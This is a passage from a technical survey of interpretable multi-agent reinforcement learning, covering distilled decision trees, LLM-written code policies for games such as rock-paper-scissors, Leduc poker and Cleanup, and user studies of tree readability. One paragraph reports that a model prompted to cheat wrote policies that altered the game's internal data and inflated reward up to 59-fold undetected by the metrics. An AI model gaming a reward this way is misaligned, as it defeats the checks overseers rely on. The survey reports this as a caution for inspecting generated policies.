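- Without the random operation, the loss in random-cross and random-grid was similar, but the busiest agents had to send more messages.
- A decision tree in place of the program led to heavy communication in all three tasks.
- Reinforcement learning that treated each request for a message as an action gave either a low loss or little communication, but not both. With 20 agents, each agent has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets of teammates to listen to.
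- When half of all links failed at random in random-grid, the program still did about as well as the transformer. The best program then had four rules instead of two, probably because asking more teammates makes up for lost messages.

The tree may have failed partly because of its training labels. They came from a calculation that used information about the whole team and limited every agent's links, while the tree had to choose links using only one agent's observations. Two agents with nearly identical observations could have different labels, and a tree has no random operation to assign them different links.

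Reviewers raised several fair objections in the published reviews of *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*. One considered it misleading to call two simple rules a program. Another noted that the error bars of many results overlap and that the method relies on every agent seeing all the others, which is a strong assumption for a team with limited bandwidth. A third wanted to see results on a task other than navigation. The rules rely on distance and direction, so it isn't clear what they would look like in a task such as a card game.

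### How much an observer can predict

Unlike Farooq and Iqbal's trees, the program is part of the policy that runs, so a reader sees the actual rules that determine which agents listen to which others, with no copying errors.

But the program decides only which teammates an agent communicates with. Neural networks still generate the messages, weigh them and choose each agent's velocity. Someone who knows the rules and everyone's positions can work out which teammate the first rule will pick, unless sensor noise changes the result. For the second rule, they can only list the teammates it might pick. They can't tell from either rule whether the agent will turn left, turn right or slow down.

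The program is more useful for diagnosing failures. If two agents collide and neither had asked the other for a message, the rules are an obvious thing to check, and an engineer could add one for that case. If they had exchanged messages, the fault is probably in a network, and the program can't help find it.

It also guarantees that messages from teammates an agent didn't pick have no direct effect on its action. The guarantee is weaker in unlabeled-goals, where agents communicate twice per step. Teammates can pass on in the second round what they heard in the first, so an agent may still indirectly receive information from teammates it didn't pick.

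For predicting behaviour, it may help more to make the agent's current aim readable. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) does this for single agents with a system called NEXUS. Readable rules choose a skill, such as "go to the surface" in a submarine game, and a neural network trained for that skill controls the movements. An observer who sees that oxygen is low can predict that the submarine will surface, but not its exact path. In one version, the rules' conditions never overlap, so exactly one rule explains each choice. In a more flexible version, several skills can qualify at once and a network picks between them, so the choice is harder to predict when the submarine is both short of oxygen and close to an enemy. A team version could show each agent's aim as well as which agents it communicates with, but NEXUS has only been tried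 on one agent at a time.

Other work focuses on the content of the messages. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) looks for patterns in the language that agents develop during training and turns those patterns into rules about what the messages mean. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) converts one agent's neural policy into a readable symbolic description, which serves as the message that another agent uses to update its own network.

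### Programs for the whole policy

In *Imitation Learning of Logical Program Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhardinger, Maucher and Maghsudi used programs to choose the agents' movements too. In their foraging game, agents on a grid collect fruit, and some fruit takes several agents to pick up. They generated many small programs that each check one fact, such as whether there is fruit to the east. They then trained decision trees on the programs' outputs to imitate a team of agents controlled by neural networks, and converted the trees into logical formulas. Fifty demonstrations gave the best results, and with too many, the search found no program.

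The neural team had two agents on a five-by-five grid. The programs could run with more agents and on larger grids without retraining, because they don't depend on the number of agents or the grid size. On the original grid, they scored 0.59 with three agents and 0.76 with four. On an 18-by-18 grid, the scores were 0.24 and 0.39. With two agents, the programs did worse than the network on the original grid but far better on larger ones. The comparison on larger grids gives the programs an advantage, because the network could only run there with a restricted view.

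Normally each agent had its own program. When all agents shared one, performance fell on every grid, apparently because they headed for the same cell or blocked each other. Eberhardinger and colleagues concluded that the programs had not learned to move around a teammate, and the agents had no way to communicate. A shared program doesn't have to cause this problem. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes one Python program for the whole team that takes each agent's number as input, so the agents can take on different roles.

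The foraging policies are also hard to read. Each one combines 25 formulas that vote on the next action, and the paper prints only the part of one formula that led an agent to pick up a fruit, because the whole program would be too large. To predict the next move, a reader has to work through all 25 formulas for every agent. The partner-choosing program has only two rules for the whole team, but it doesn't explain the agents' moves.

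None of these studies asked people to predict what a team would do. Krishnan and colleagues define interpretability partly by whether people can predict a model's behaviour, but they leave testing this to future work. *DiPRL* also lists as an open question whether its programs are easier to understand. To test a partly readable team, researchers could show one group of people the agents' positions and the program, show another group only the positions, and compare how well each group predicts where each agent will go next.

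## Readable policies made without copying a neural team

Distillation needs a trained neural team to copy, but several newer methods don't. In some, a language model writes the policy as code, and in others a learning algorithm trains a decision tree directly in the environment. The first use of language models in this field was more limited. Lelis used one to propose initial programs, which an ordinary local search then improved.

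### Programs written to beat other programs

The most developed of the code-writing methods comes from Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (CSRO). It adapts policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for competitive games that builds up a set of policies by repeatedly adding one that beats the current set. The oracle is the component that produces each new policy. In PSRO it is normally reinforcement learning with a neural network. In CSRO it is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes a Python program. Each round runs as follows:

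1. Play all the programs in the set against each other and record the average results.
2. From these results, calculate the equilibrium mixture, which gives each program a share such that no program in the set can beat the mixture on average.
3. Write a prompt with the rules of the game, the required format and the opponents in the mixture, either as source code or as summaries that a language model has written.
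4. Have the model write a program to beat the mixture.
5. Test the program and, in some variants, have the model revise it.
6. Add the program to the set.

Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors and the first program always plays rock. The model only has to beat rock, so it might write a program that always plays paper. The mixture is then all paper, and the third program might always play scissors. With all three in the set, the mixture gives each a weight of one third, and no fixed move can beat it. The model then has to write a cleverer program, such as one that looks for patterns in its opponent's moves.

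The three variants differ in step 5. The zero-shot variant keeps the first program the model writes. Linear refinement tests the program against the mixture and, if it loses on average, gives the model the result and asks for another attempt, up to ten times. The third variant uses AlphaEvolve, which runs many such refinements at once. It keeps separate populations of programs, picks good ones and asks the model to modify them.

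### Forty-three opponents at rock-paper-scissors

Hennes and colleagues ran CSRO for 20 rounds on a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 throws per game. They tested the final mixture against 43 hand-written bots from past programming competitions, none of which it had trained against. Some bots are trivial, such as one that always plays rock, while the best use many methods at once to look for patterns.

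The return is wins minus losses. The aggregate score is the average return over the 43 bots minus the loss to the most damaging one, so it penalises a player that beats weak bots but loses heavily to one bot. The table shows means over five runs for the CSRO variants, except AlphaEvolve, which had three.

| Method | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement, code of top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 ± 9.8 |
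| Linear refinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 ± 21.4 |
| Zero-shot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 ± 11.4 |
| AlphaEvolve, summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 ± 21.6 |
| Language model playing directly | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 ± 41.5 |

The language model that plays directly, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, predicts the opponent's next move from the history and plays the counter-move. It scored about the same as the best CSRO variant, but it needs 1,000 model calls per game. Linear refinement needs at most 220 calls to write all its programs (20 rounds of up to 11 attempts), plus any calls for summaries. The programs then play without model calls.

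The neural baseline is too weak to show that programs are better than networks at this game. A player that chooses at random breaks even on average against every bot, so its aggregate score is close to zero. The baseline's score of −532.1 means its training went badly wrong. Another agent trained by self-play, which Hennes and colleagues cite from earlier work, scored 148.5, more than any CSRO variant averaged.

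The best CSRO result also comes from one of 14 settings that Hennes and colleagues tried on the same 43 bots, and nearby settings did much worse. When linear refinement received summaries of the top five opponents instead of their code, the score fell from 122.1 to −44.3 ± 105.7. When it received the code of only those opponents with at least a minimum share of the mixture, the score fell to −125.8 ± 101.6. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the mixture often consists mostly of one recent program, so this filter leaves the model with only one opponent's code. Information about opponents clearly matters, since the zero-shot variant, which received none, lost by 614 to the opponent it did worst against.

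### Three opponents at poker

The second game was Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker played with two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player has one private card, and a shared card appears between the two rounds of betting. A match lasts 100 hands, so a program can learn its opponent's habits. The test opponents were a nearly optimal strategy calculated with the CFR+ algorithm, a bot that always calls, and a bot that folds whenever it can. The table gives average returns over three runs.

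| Method | Against CFR+ | Against always-call | Against always-fold | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| Linear refinement | −9.8 | 83.8 | 57.3 | 34.0 |
| Zero-shot | −19.6 | 99.7 | 41.0 | 20.7 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 | −45.0 |
| CFR+ | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 39.8 |

More refinement improved the aggregate score here, and AlphaEvolve scored slightly higher than CFR+. This lead comes entirely from play against the always-call bot. CFR+ did better against the other two opponents, although it never adapts. The smaller losses to CFR+ are better evidence for the method, because they show that refinement made the programs harder to beat.

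### Reading the programs

Hennes and colleagues wanted to test whether the programs are "demonstrably more interpretable" than neural policies. They relied on their own reading of two of the best programs, and did not ask anyone else to read one or predict its next move. Including comments, the rock-paper-scissors program is about 340 lines long and the poker program about 410. The scores in the tables are for mixtures of programs, so a reader may have to understand several of this size.

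The rock-paper-scissors program has 32 simple predictors. One predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move, and others look up what the opponent did after the same recent sequence. Each predictor has a score, which the program multiplies by 0.985 after every throw and raises by 1 if the prediction was right. The predictors then vote on the opponent's next move, with votes weighted by the fifth power of their scores. In the long run, a predictor that is always right has three times the score of one that is right a third of the time, and therefore 3⁵ = 243 times the vote. A programmer can understand this principle in a few minutes, but predicting a particular move by the program requires keeping track of all 32 predictors over hundreds of throws.

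The poker program chooses the action with the highest expected value. It estimates its chance of winning if the cards are shown, and it counts how often the opponent has folded in similar positions. For a raise, it calculates

P(fold) × pot + (1 − P(fold)) × (chance of winning × final pot − cost of raising)

Suppose the pot is 6, the program has a 20% chance of winning, and a raise costs 4. If the opponent calls, the final pot is 14, and the raise is worth 0.2 × 14 − 4 = −1.2. If the opponent always folds, the raise is worth the whole pot, 6. Staying in without betting is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The program therefore bluffs against an opponent that always folds, but not against one that always calls. Because the policy is code, a reader can see the reason for the bluff in one formula.

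However, the comment at the top of the poker program describes a different strategy, in which the bot adjusts a single "bravery" parameter to the opponent's behaviour. The code contains no such parameter. The model was prompted to edit an existing program in small pieces, so the comment may be left over from an earlier version. Someone who read only the comments would get a plausible but wrong explanation.

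Both programs also contain errors that their authors don't mention. When the poker program holds a King, the five cards it can't see are two Jacks, two Queens and one King, so the probability that the opponent has the other King is 1/5. The program treats the three ranks as equally likely instead of counting the unseen cards, so it starts from 1/3 before adjusting for the betting. In the rock-paper-scissors program, the part that Hennes and colleagues call the most advanced tries to work out how the opponent predicts the program's moves. In one of its five cases, this part looks up the last move in the wrong format, finds nothing and makes no prediction.

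Code has the advantage that people can find mistakes like these by reading it, which nobody could do by looking at a network's weights. But someone who knows both Python and the game has to read the code line by line. A clear summary of the strategy is not enough, whether a language model or a researcher wrote it.

### One program for ten agents

CSRO's games have opponents but no teammates. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used language models to write policies for games in which ten agents do better if they cooperate. In Cleanup, agents collect apples worth 1 point each, but apples grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean, and an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. In Gathering, the agents share a field of apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game.

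The model writes one Python function, which all ten agents run. It then receives the results and revises the function three times. Gallego compared feedback that gave only the average reward per agent with feedback that added measures such as how equally the agents shared the reward. In Cleanup with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the group's reward per step was 1.79 with the reward-only feedback and 2.75 with the fuller feedback, although the ranges over three runs overlap. In Gathering, the results were almost the same, at 4.58 and 4.59.

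Gallego's explanation is that the average reward in Cleanup can be low either because too few agents clean and the apples stop growing, or because too many clean and waste points. The model can use the extra measures to identify which mistake it has made, since agents stop finding apples early in the episode when too few clean, and cleaners earn far less than the others when too many do. The programs written with fuller feedback adjusted the number of cleaners to the level of pollution, while those written from reward alone assigned fixed roles.

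Unlike IVIPER's trees, every agent trains beside the teammates it will actually have. A shared program can also express a division of labour very briefly. In the follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a coding agent rewrote the instructions to include the rule

(agent's number + ⌊step / T⌋) mod n

where n is the number of agents and T is the length of a shift. Suppose n is 10, T is 50, and an agent cleans whenever the result is 0 or 1. Two agents are then always cleaning, and each agent cleans for 100 of every 500 steps. When the coding agent aimed to help the worst-off agent, programs with this kind of rota raised that agent's return from below −80 to 290 with Gemini. The group's reward per step was 3.16, compared with 3.20 when the aim was total reward.

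The task is easier than the ones for distilled trees for two reasons. The program sees the full state of the game, so an agent knows where everyone is, unlike Farooq and Iqbal's drones. One function also controls all the agents, which, as *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* points out, turns a conflict between self-interested agents into a scheduling problem. The results show that a language model can write a good schedule, but not that agents would still cooperate if each had its own program and interests.

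A policy written as code can also alter the game's internal data, which a decision tree can't do. When Gallego prompted a model to cheat, it found five ways to do this, which raised the reward by a factor of up to 59. The measures of fairness and cooperation also improved, so the scores didn't reveal the cheating. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs, but anyone inspecting generated policies has to check for it.

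### A tree that predicts the partner

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Co-π-tree, which uses one tree to predict the partner's current action and another to choose the agent's own. The method distils the reasoning of a language model, GPT-4o, so it needs no neural policy to copy.

The method was tested in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, dish it up and deliver it for 20 points. GPT-4o writes both trees in words and then turns them into Python. After a trial with a partner, GPT-4o reads a record of the game, picks the branch that wasted the most time and rewrites it. The method keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the best so far, and stops after ten rounds.

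The prediction tree in the printed example has nine rules. One predicts that a partner who has just delivered a soup and has empty hands will fetch a dish. An engineer can compare such a rule with what partners do, which is much harder with a hidden assumption such as IVIPER's reliance on expert teammates.

The final trees played with partners that had not been used to build them. Zhang and colleagues report that the trees earned 35.4% more reward than the average of eight other methods. Averaged over five kitchens and both roles, the trees scored 153.6, only about 6% more than the best of the eight (144.4), which queries a language model during play. The best neural method averaged 119.2. Some of the lead over the neural methods may come from hand-written code that plans the agent's movements, since the tree only has to choose tasks such as "pick up an onion".

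The explicit predictions did not always help. A version whose action tree ignored them did better with computer partners in six of the ten combinations of kitchen and role. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these partners were hard to predict. The full version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens when paired with 20 human volunteers. In a kitchen where the cooks must pass items over a counter, the tree learned the habits of its training partner and did worse with partners who passed things differently.

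The printed action tree is actually a list of rules, some of which conflict. For example, two rules conflict when the agent's hands are empty, every pot is full, a soup is ready, and the agent last predicted that its partner would fetch a dish. The earlier rule sends the agent for an onion, and the later one sends it for a dish. The reader has to check the Python version to find out which one the agent follows. The study with volunteers measured only how well they played with the agent, so it doesn't show whether people can understand the rules.

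### Trees trained directly

Reinforcement learning can also train a tree without an expert or a language model. Gradient descent can't adjust an ordinary yes-or-no test, because a tiny change in the threshold usually changes no decision. A soft tree replaces each test with a probability. It sends an observation left with probability σ(w·o + b), where o is the observation, w and b are adjustable numbers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two branches along a path have probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the leaf at the end has a weight of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Every leaf contributes to the result, which changes smoothly with w and b.

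*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave each of three units in the strategy game StarCraft II a copy of the same differentiable decision tree. The tree did about as well as a neural network and more than twice as well as a decision tree fitted to a fixed batch of data. The readable version showed that the units attack often and never move in conflicting directions, which keeps them together.

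*MIXRTs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended soft trees to larger teams. The tests inside its trees also use a summary of earlier steps, which gives the trees a memory that VIPER's trees lack. During training, a second group of trees combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team. In a StarCraft battle of five marines against six, MIXRTs won 71.9% of games, and VDN, a standard neural method, won 74.0%. With eight marines against nine, MIXRTs won 84.8% and VDN 75.8%. These differences are within the variation between runs, so the trees seem to lose little or nothing in performance.

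The trees are far from readable, though. An agent's policy combines 32 trees of depth three, with 224 tests in total, and each test weighs every feature. Even in the smallest battle, the model has 20,880 parameters. Liu and colleagues did not show the trees to the 20 people in their study because there were too many features for non-experts. Participants instead rated the helpfulness of the weights that show how much each agent contributes to the team, giving them an average of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for VDN. This is encouraging for the weights, but the study didn't test whether people can understand the trees.

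One remedy is to turn a soft tree into an ordinary one after training, by keeping one feature per test and making each test yes-or-no. But *SMOSE* (2024) warns that this can greatly reduce performance. The conversion is itself a kind of copying, so it can reintroduce the loss that direct training was supposed to avoid.

Evolution can work with yes-or-no tests from the start. Crespi, Custode and Iacca, in *Towards Interpretable Policies in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, combined it with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience. In this family of methods, evolution varies the tests in the tree, and each leaf learns which action works best in the situations that reach it. Their agents learned to coordinate in Battlefield, a game between two groups. Crespi, Ferigo and colleagues developed the idea further in *A Population-Based Approach for Multi-Agent Interpretable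 Reinforcement Learning*, and *A coach-based quality-diversity approach for multi-agent interpretable reinforcement learning* added a coach agent to the team. The main drawback is that each candidate tree has to play before it can be evaluated, and *SMOSE* notes that this kind of search needs a very large number of interactions with the environment. That would be a serious problem in a slow simulator such as the one for traffic lights.

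### When to start from a neural team

A policy built from scratch has no copying errors, but it may still perform worse than a neural team would have. This loss is harder to detect because there may be no strong neural team to compare it with. Liu and colleagues could show that their trees were competitive only because they also trained good neural teams. CSRO's neural baseline was too weak for this comparison, and Gallego's only learning baseline was a simple table of action values.

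A new program explains nothing about a neural team already in use. An investigator who wants to know why two drones collided needs an account of the networks that were flying them. A tree distilled from those networks can give one, with some errors, while a program that a language model wrote for the same task might avoid the collision for unrelated reasons. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives For Direct Interpretability In Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer to explain trained networks directly rather than build readable models, which they argue do not scale well to complex tasks and interactions between agents. The MIXRTs results partly support this argument, since its trees performed as well as the networks only when they were too large to read.

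Writing the policy directly is more attractive if no neural team exists yet or the owner is willing to replace it. It is likely to work best when people can describe the situation in a few words or numbers, as in Overcooked, because the language model needs such a description to write sensible rules. How well it works also depends on the language model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are no longer the strongest available.

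Hennes, Gallego, Zhang and their colleagues did not compare their policies with trees distilled from a good expert, so it is hard to tell which approach gives the better team when the policies take equal effort to read. The seven-junction Ingolstadt corridor would be a good place to compare them. A language model could write a program for each junction with at most 15 tests, the same limit as for HYDRAVIPER's trees. Both methods would use the same queue counts and the same number of simulated afternoons.

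## How large a tree people can read

A limit of 15 tests per tree is easy to enforce, but whether people can read such a tree depends on what they need from it. An investigator asking why one agent turned left needs to follow only one path through one tree. An engineer who must approve a tree before it runs has to understand all of it. Anyone who works alongside the team of agents has to predict what several trees will do at once.

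The effort of reading a tree grows with its depth, at a different rate for each task. In a tree of depth d, following one decision takes at most d tests, while reading the whole tree means reading at most 2ᵈ leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) explains that each leaf amounts to one if-then rule. A full tree of depth four is therefore a set of 16 rules. With three agents, each with its own tree of depth d, the leaves can combine in up to (2ᵈ)³ ways.

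| Depth | Tests on one path | Leaves in one tree | Combinations for three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 6 | 64 | 262,144 |

All these numbers are maximums. Going from depth four to depth six adds only two tests to a path, but it multiplies the leaves by four and the combinations by 64.

A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output without a computer. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two senses of the word, neither of which covers a team of agents. In the first, the person reproduces the calculation behind a single action, and in the second, they read through the whole policy. A tree with a thousand leaves may be easy to simulate in the first sense, because finding one action takes only one path, but hopeless in the second.

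### Following one path

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the shared StarCraft tree, includes a small user study. Participants answered five prompts with each of three aids: a decision tree, a neural network and a decision list, which is a chain of rules checked in order. They rated the tree and the list significantly more usable and interpretable than the network, and finished significantly faster with them. The differences were large, but the statistics fit a sample of only 15 participants who each used all three aids. Ratings and times don't show whether people answered correctly, and comparing formats doesn't show at what size a tree becomes difficult to read.

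*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment on whether people get the answer right. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Each participant saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability) and a small neural network with three hidden units. They tried to work out each model's yes-or-no output for one input, then for a slightly changed input. The table shows how many were right.

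| Model | First input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Trees clearly did best, but 77% is not very high when guessing would get 50%. If everyone who failed to follow the tree guessed, only about 54% of participants followed it, and half of the remaining 46% guessed right. The participants were members of the public with at least a high school education, so engineers would probably do better.

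Slack and colleagues also counted the basic operations that each input required. In their example tree, an input takes three operations per test plus two, so one that goes through five tests takes 17 operations and one that goes through ten takes 32. With trees, people were less accurate and took longer as the number of operations increased. The experiment didn't identify a number of tests beyond which people can no longer follow a tree.

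In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues varied tree size more systematically. They asked 69 people, including both novices and experts in data mining, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The trees dealt with a subject the participants knew. The study recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct and how hard the question seemed. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question, which ranged from one to seven. It mattered more than the number of leaves or the depth of the whole tree.

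This result supports limiting tree depth for people who only need to explain single decisions. It also suggests that some questions about a tree can be much harder than others. But no tree in the survey had more than 11 leaves, the number in the traffic-light tree that HYDRAVIPER produced for a junction in Ingolstadt. A full tree of depth six has almost six times as many.

Time may be a more sensitive measure than accuracy. Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in all, in which more complex sets of rules took people longer to use but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Readers can apparently make up for some complexity by going slowly. That is fine for an accident investigation, but less so for an operator with seconds to decide whether to override an agent.

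### Holding a whole tree in mind

People find it much harder to apply a tree from memory than to follow one they can see. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) compares two ways of summarizing the results of a database search, one of which uses a decision tree. Participants sorted records into categories, first with the summary in front of them and later from memory. The tree had a depth of seven, with ten leaves for the records of interest. Participants were accurate while they could see its rules, but much less accurate from memory. They also spent little time on the memory questions, perhaps because they soon realized that more time wouldn't help.

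A set of ten rules, each with up to seven conditions, has at most 70 conditions. A full tree of depth four has 16 rules with four conditions each, or 64 in total, although many repeat. A tree that looks small may therefore be about as much to remember as one that people failed to memorize.

An engineer can usually look at the tree while checking it, but still has to compare rules from different branches to find out whether the tree ever sends a drone towards a teammate. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) notes that keeping an overview gets harder as the number of rules grows.

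Researchers can choose a tree to suit its readers. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used decision trees to teach people to recognize suspected cases of cancer. A tree with more rules contains more knowledge but can overload the learner. They found that a tree's characteristics correlated with how well people understood it, and they trained a model on these results to predict how well people would understand other trees. When they used the model to select trees for a second task, about Crohn's disease, people understood and classified the cases significantly better. The best size therefore depends on the learners and the task, and researchers can estimate it from experiments instead of fixing it in advance.

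### Foreseeing what a team will do

A reader who can see every agent's observations and tree can work out the team's next move by following one path per agent. This takes at most 12 tests for three trees of depth four, and at most 28 for the seven junctions in Ingolstadt. Each extra path adds a chance of error. If a reader follows each tree correctly 77% of the time and the errors are independent, the predictions for three trees will all be right 46% of the time.

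The errors are probably not independent, because some people are better at reading trees than others. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, 64% of participants answered both questions about the tree correctly, compared with the 60% that independent errors would give. The 46% is also only a rough guide, because those trees had two possible outputs, while agents often have five or more actions.

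Predicting further ahead is much harder because, after each step, the reader has to work out where every agent will be and then follow all the paths again. An episode of cooperative navigation has 25 steps, so this could take 300 tests for three agents. If the reader makes a mistake, they start the next step from the wrong situation, so errors can compound as they do in behavioural cloning.

An alternative is to study the possible combinations of leaves in advance. Fewer combinations can occur when the trees share tests. Three trees of depth four have at most 16³ = 4,096 combinations. If all three begin with the same test on something every agent observes, such as whether an alarm is on, each tree has eight leaves for "on" and eight for "off", so the number falls to 2 × 8³ = 1,024. If the next level of tests is also the same in all the trees, it falls to 4 × 4³ = 256.

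Different tests can rule out combinations too. If agent 1 is to the left of a landmark and agent 2 is to the left of agent 1, then agent 2 can't be to the right of the landmark. Many of the remaining combinations lead to the same moves, because three agents with five actions each have only 125 joint actions. An engineer could have a computer list the combinations that occur in rollouts, then read the common ones first, but a rare combination might cause a collision.

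Testing whether people can predict a team's moves requires a baseline, because they may guess many moves from the agents' positions alone. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) has a suitable scoring rule, designed for a study that compares trees with text as explanations of a single agent. Participants answer four prediction questions in each of two phases and rate their confidence in each answer from 0.2 to 1. Each phase's score adds the confidence ratings for correct answers and subtracts those for wrong ones. The final score is the second phase's score minus the first's.

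For example, a person who gets two of the first four answers right, with a confidence of 0.4 each time, scores 0 for that phase. If the same person then gets all four right with a confidence of 0.8, they score 3.2 in the second phase, an improvement of 3.2. Confident mistakes lose the most points because they are dangerous for someone working next to a robot. For a team of agents, people could give all the agents' moves at once, with the trees available only in the second phase.

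### What depth leaves out

Depth doesn't measure whether the features in a tree mean anything to the reader. Slack and colleagues gave their inputs names such as "a" and "b" to prevent participants from using outside knowledge. Similarly, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) told participants in its questionnaire to rely only on the structure of the model. These restrictions help isolate the effect of structure, but a traffic engineer reading "more than six cars waiting to turn left" has an advantage over someone reading "feature 17 > 6", and can also notice when a rule is absurd. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* acknowledges that a larger tree with clear features may be more readable than a smaller one with obscure features.

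Trees of the same depth can also have very different shapes. A full tree of depth six has 64 leaves, but a tree of the same depth has only seven if every test before the last has one branch that ends in a leaf and one that leads to the next test. If half the situations that reach each test in the smaller tree end there, a reader needs about two tests on average, while the full tree always takes six. Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that reflects this difference, a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves. If each leaf's weight is the share of situations that reach it, the sum is the average number of tests. Simple measures miss such differences, and Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) point out that several earlier surveys had found a poor match between a tree's size and how well people understood it.

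Repeated subtrees can make a tree look more complicated than its policy. Suppose an agent should move if its landmark is free and the path is clear, or if a teammate has asked for help and is nearby. Otherwise it should wait. The tree has to test the two facts about the teammate in two separate branches, one for when the landmark is taken and one for when it is free but the path is blocked. It therefore needs six tests and seven leaves for a rule about four facts. Adding a third pair of conditions increases this to 14 tests and 15 leaves. A reader who notices the copies has much less to learn than the leaf count suggests, and a program can state each pair once.

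Complicated tests reduce the number of leaves without necessarily making the tree easier to read. In *Literati* (2026), a test can be more complex than a single threshold, for example checking whether a number lies within a range. On one dataset, such trees needed 25 leaves to match the accuracy of ordinary trees with 35. On another, they needed 20 instead of 40.

The experiment by Slack and colleagues adds to the evidence that weighted sums, like those in RGMDT's tests, are hard for most people. Participants who worked out a single sum of two to five inputs, using a worksheet that guided them through the arithmetic, were right 64% of the time, compared with 77% when they followed a whole path through a tree. Part of the difficulty was putting the sum into a formula with an exponent, which RGMDT's tests don't require. But a path through one of RGMDT's trees can contain several weighted sums.

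### Scores without human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues developed two automatic measures. They distilled neural experts into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, trees with weighted sums, linear formulas and small neural networks. To compare different kinds of policy, they rewrote the policies as plain Python code with every operation written out. They measured how long the code took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

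The two measures gave different rankings. By running time, trees were more readable than networks, but by file size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best balance of readability and reward came from a small neural network on a spacecraft-landing task and from a tree on Pong.

Kohler and colleagues checked the measures against findings from earlier user studies, such as that people understand trees better than formulas. They didn't ask anyone to read the policies from their own study. The check supports the broad ranking of formats, but it doesn't show that the measures correctly predict which of two trees is easier to read.

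Size in bytes and running time may not always reflect how easily people can read a policy. Changing "s[0]" to "cart_position" makes the code easier to understand, but it adds nine bytes every time the name appears, so the policy scores as less readable. A processor can multiply two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but most people take much longer to multiply them, so running time will tend to make weighted sums look easier than they are.

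Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the readability scores from the properties of each task. The number of values in the observation was the most important property for both running time (81% of the total importance) and size (36%). In many team tasks, each extra teammate adds values to everyone's observation, so individual trees may become harder to read as the team grows.

Another approach is to have a language model compare trees. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which covers trees that choose streaming video quality, includes a prompt that gives a model two trees and asks which is more comprehensible. A separate prompt for rewriting a tree says that developers look for few layers and for features that are as consistent as possible within each layer or subtree. The second criterion is useful because neither depth nor leaf count measures it. But a language model can take in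 a thousand-leaf tree at once, so its limits differ from a person's, and researchers should compare its judgments with those of human readers. The model that Cohen Arbiv and colleagues used to select trees has a better basis because they trained it on people's actual results and tested it with people again.

### Pruning a tree after training

If a tree is too big, it may be possible to prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves and measures readability by the number of leaves. Its most successful method counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the smaller tree to measure its reward. If the reward falls too far, the method splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately. It also merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action, as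 Chen did for the traffic-light tree.

The minimum acceptable reward in round i is

min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ)

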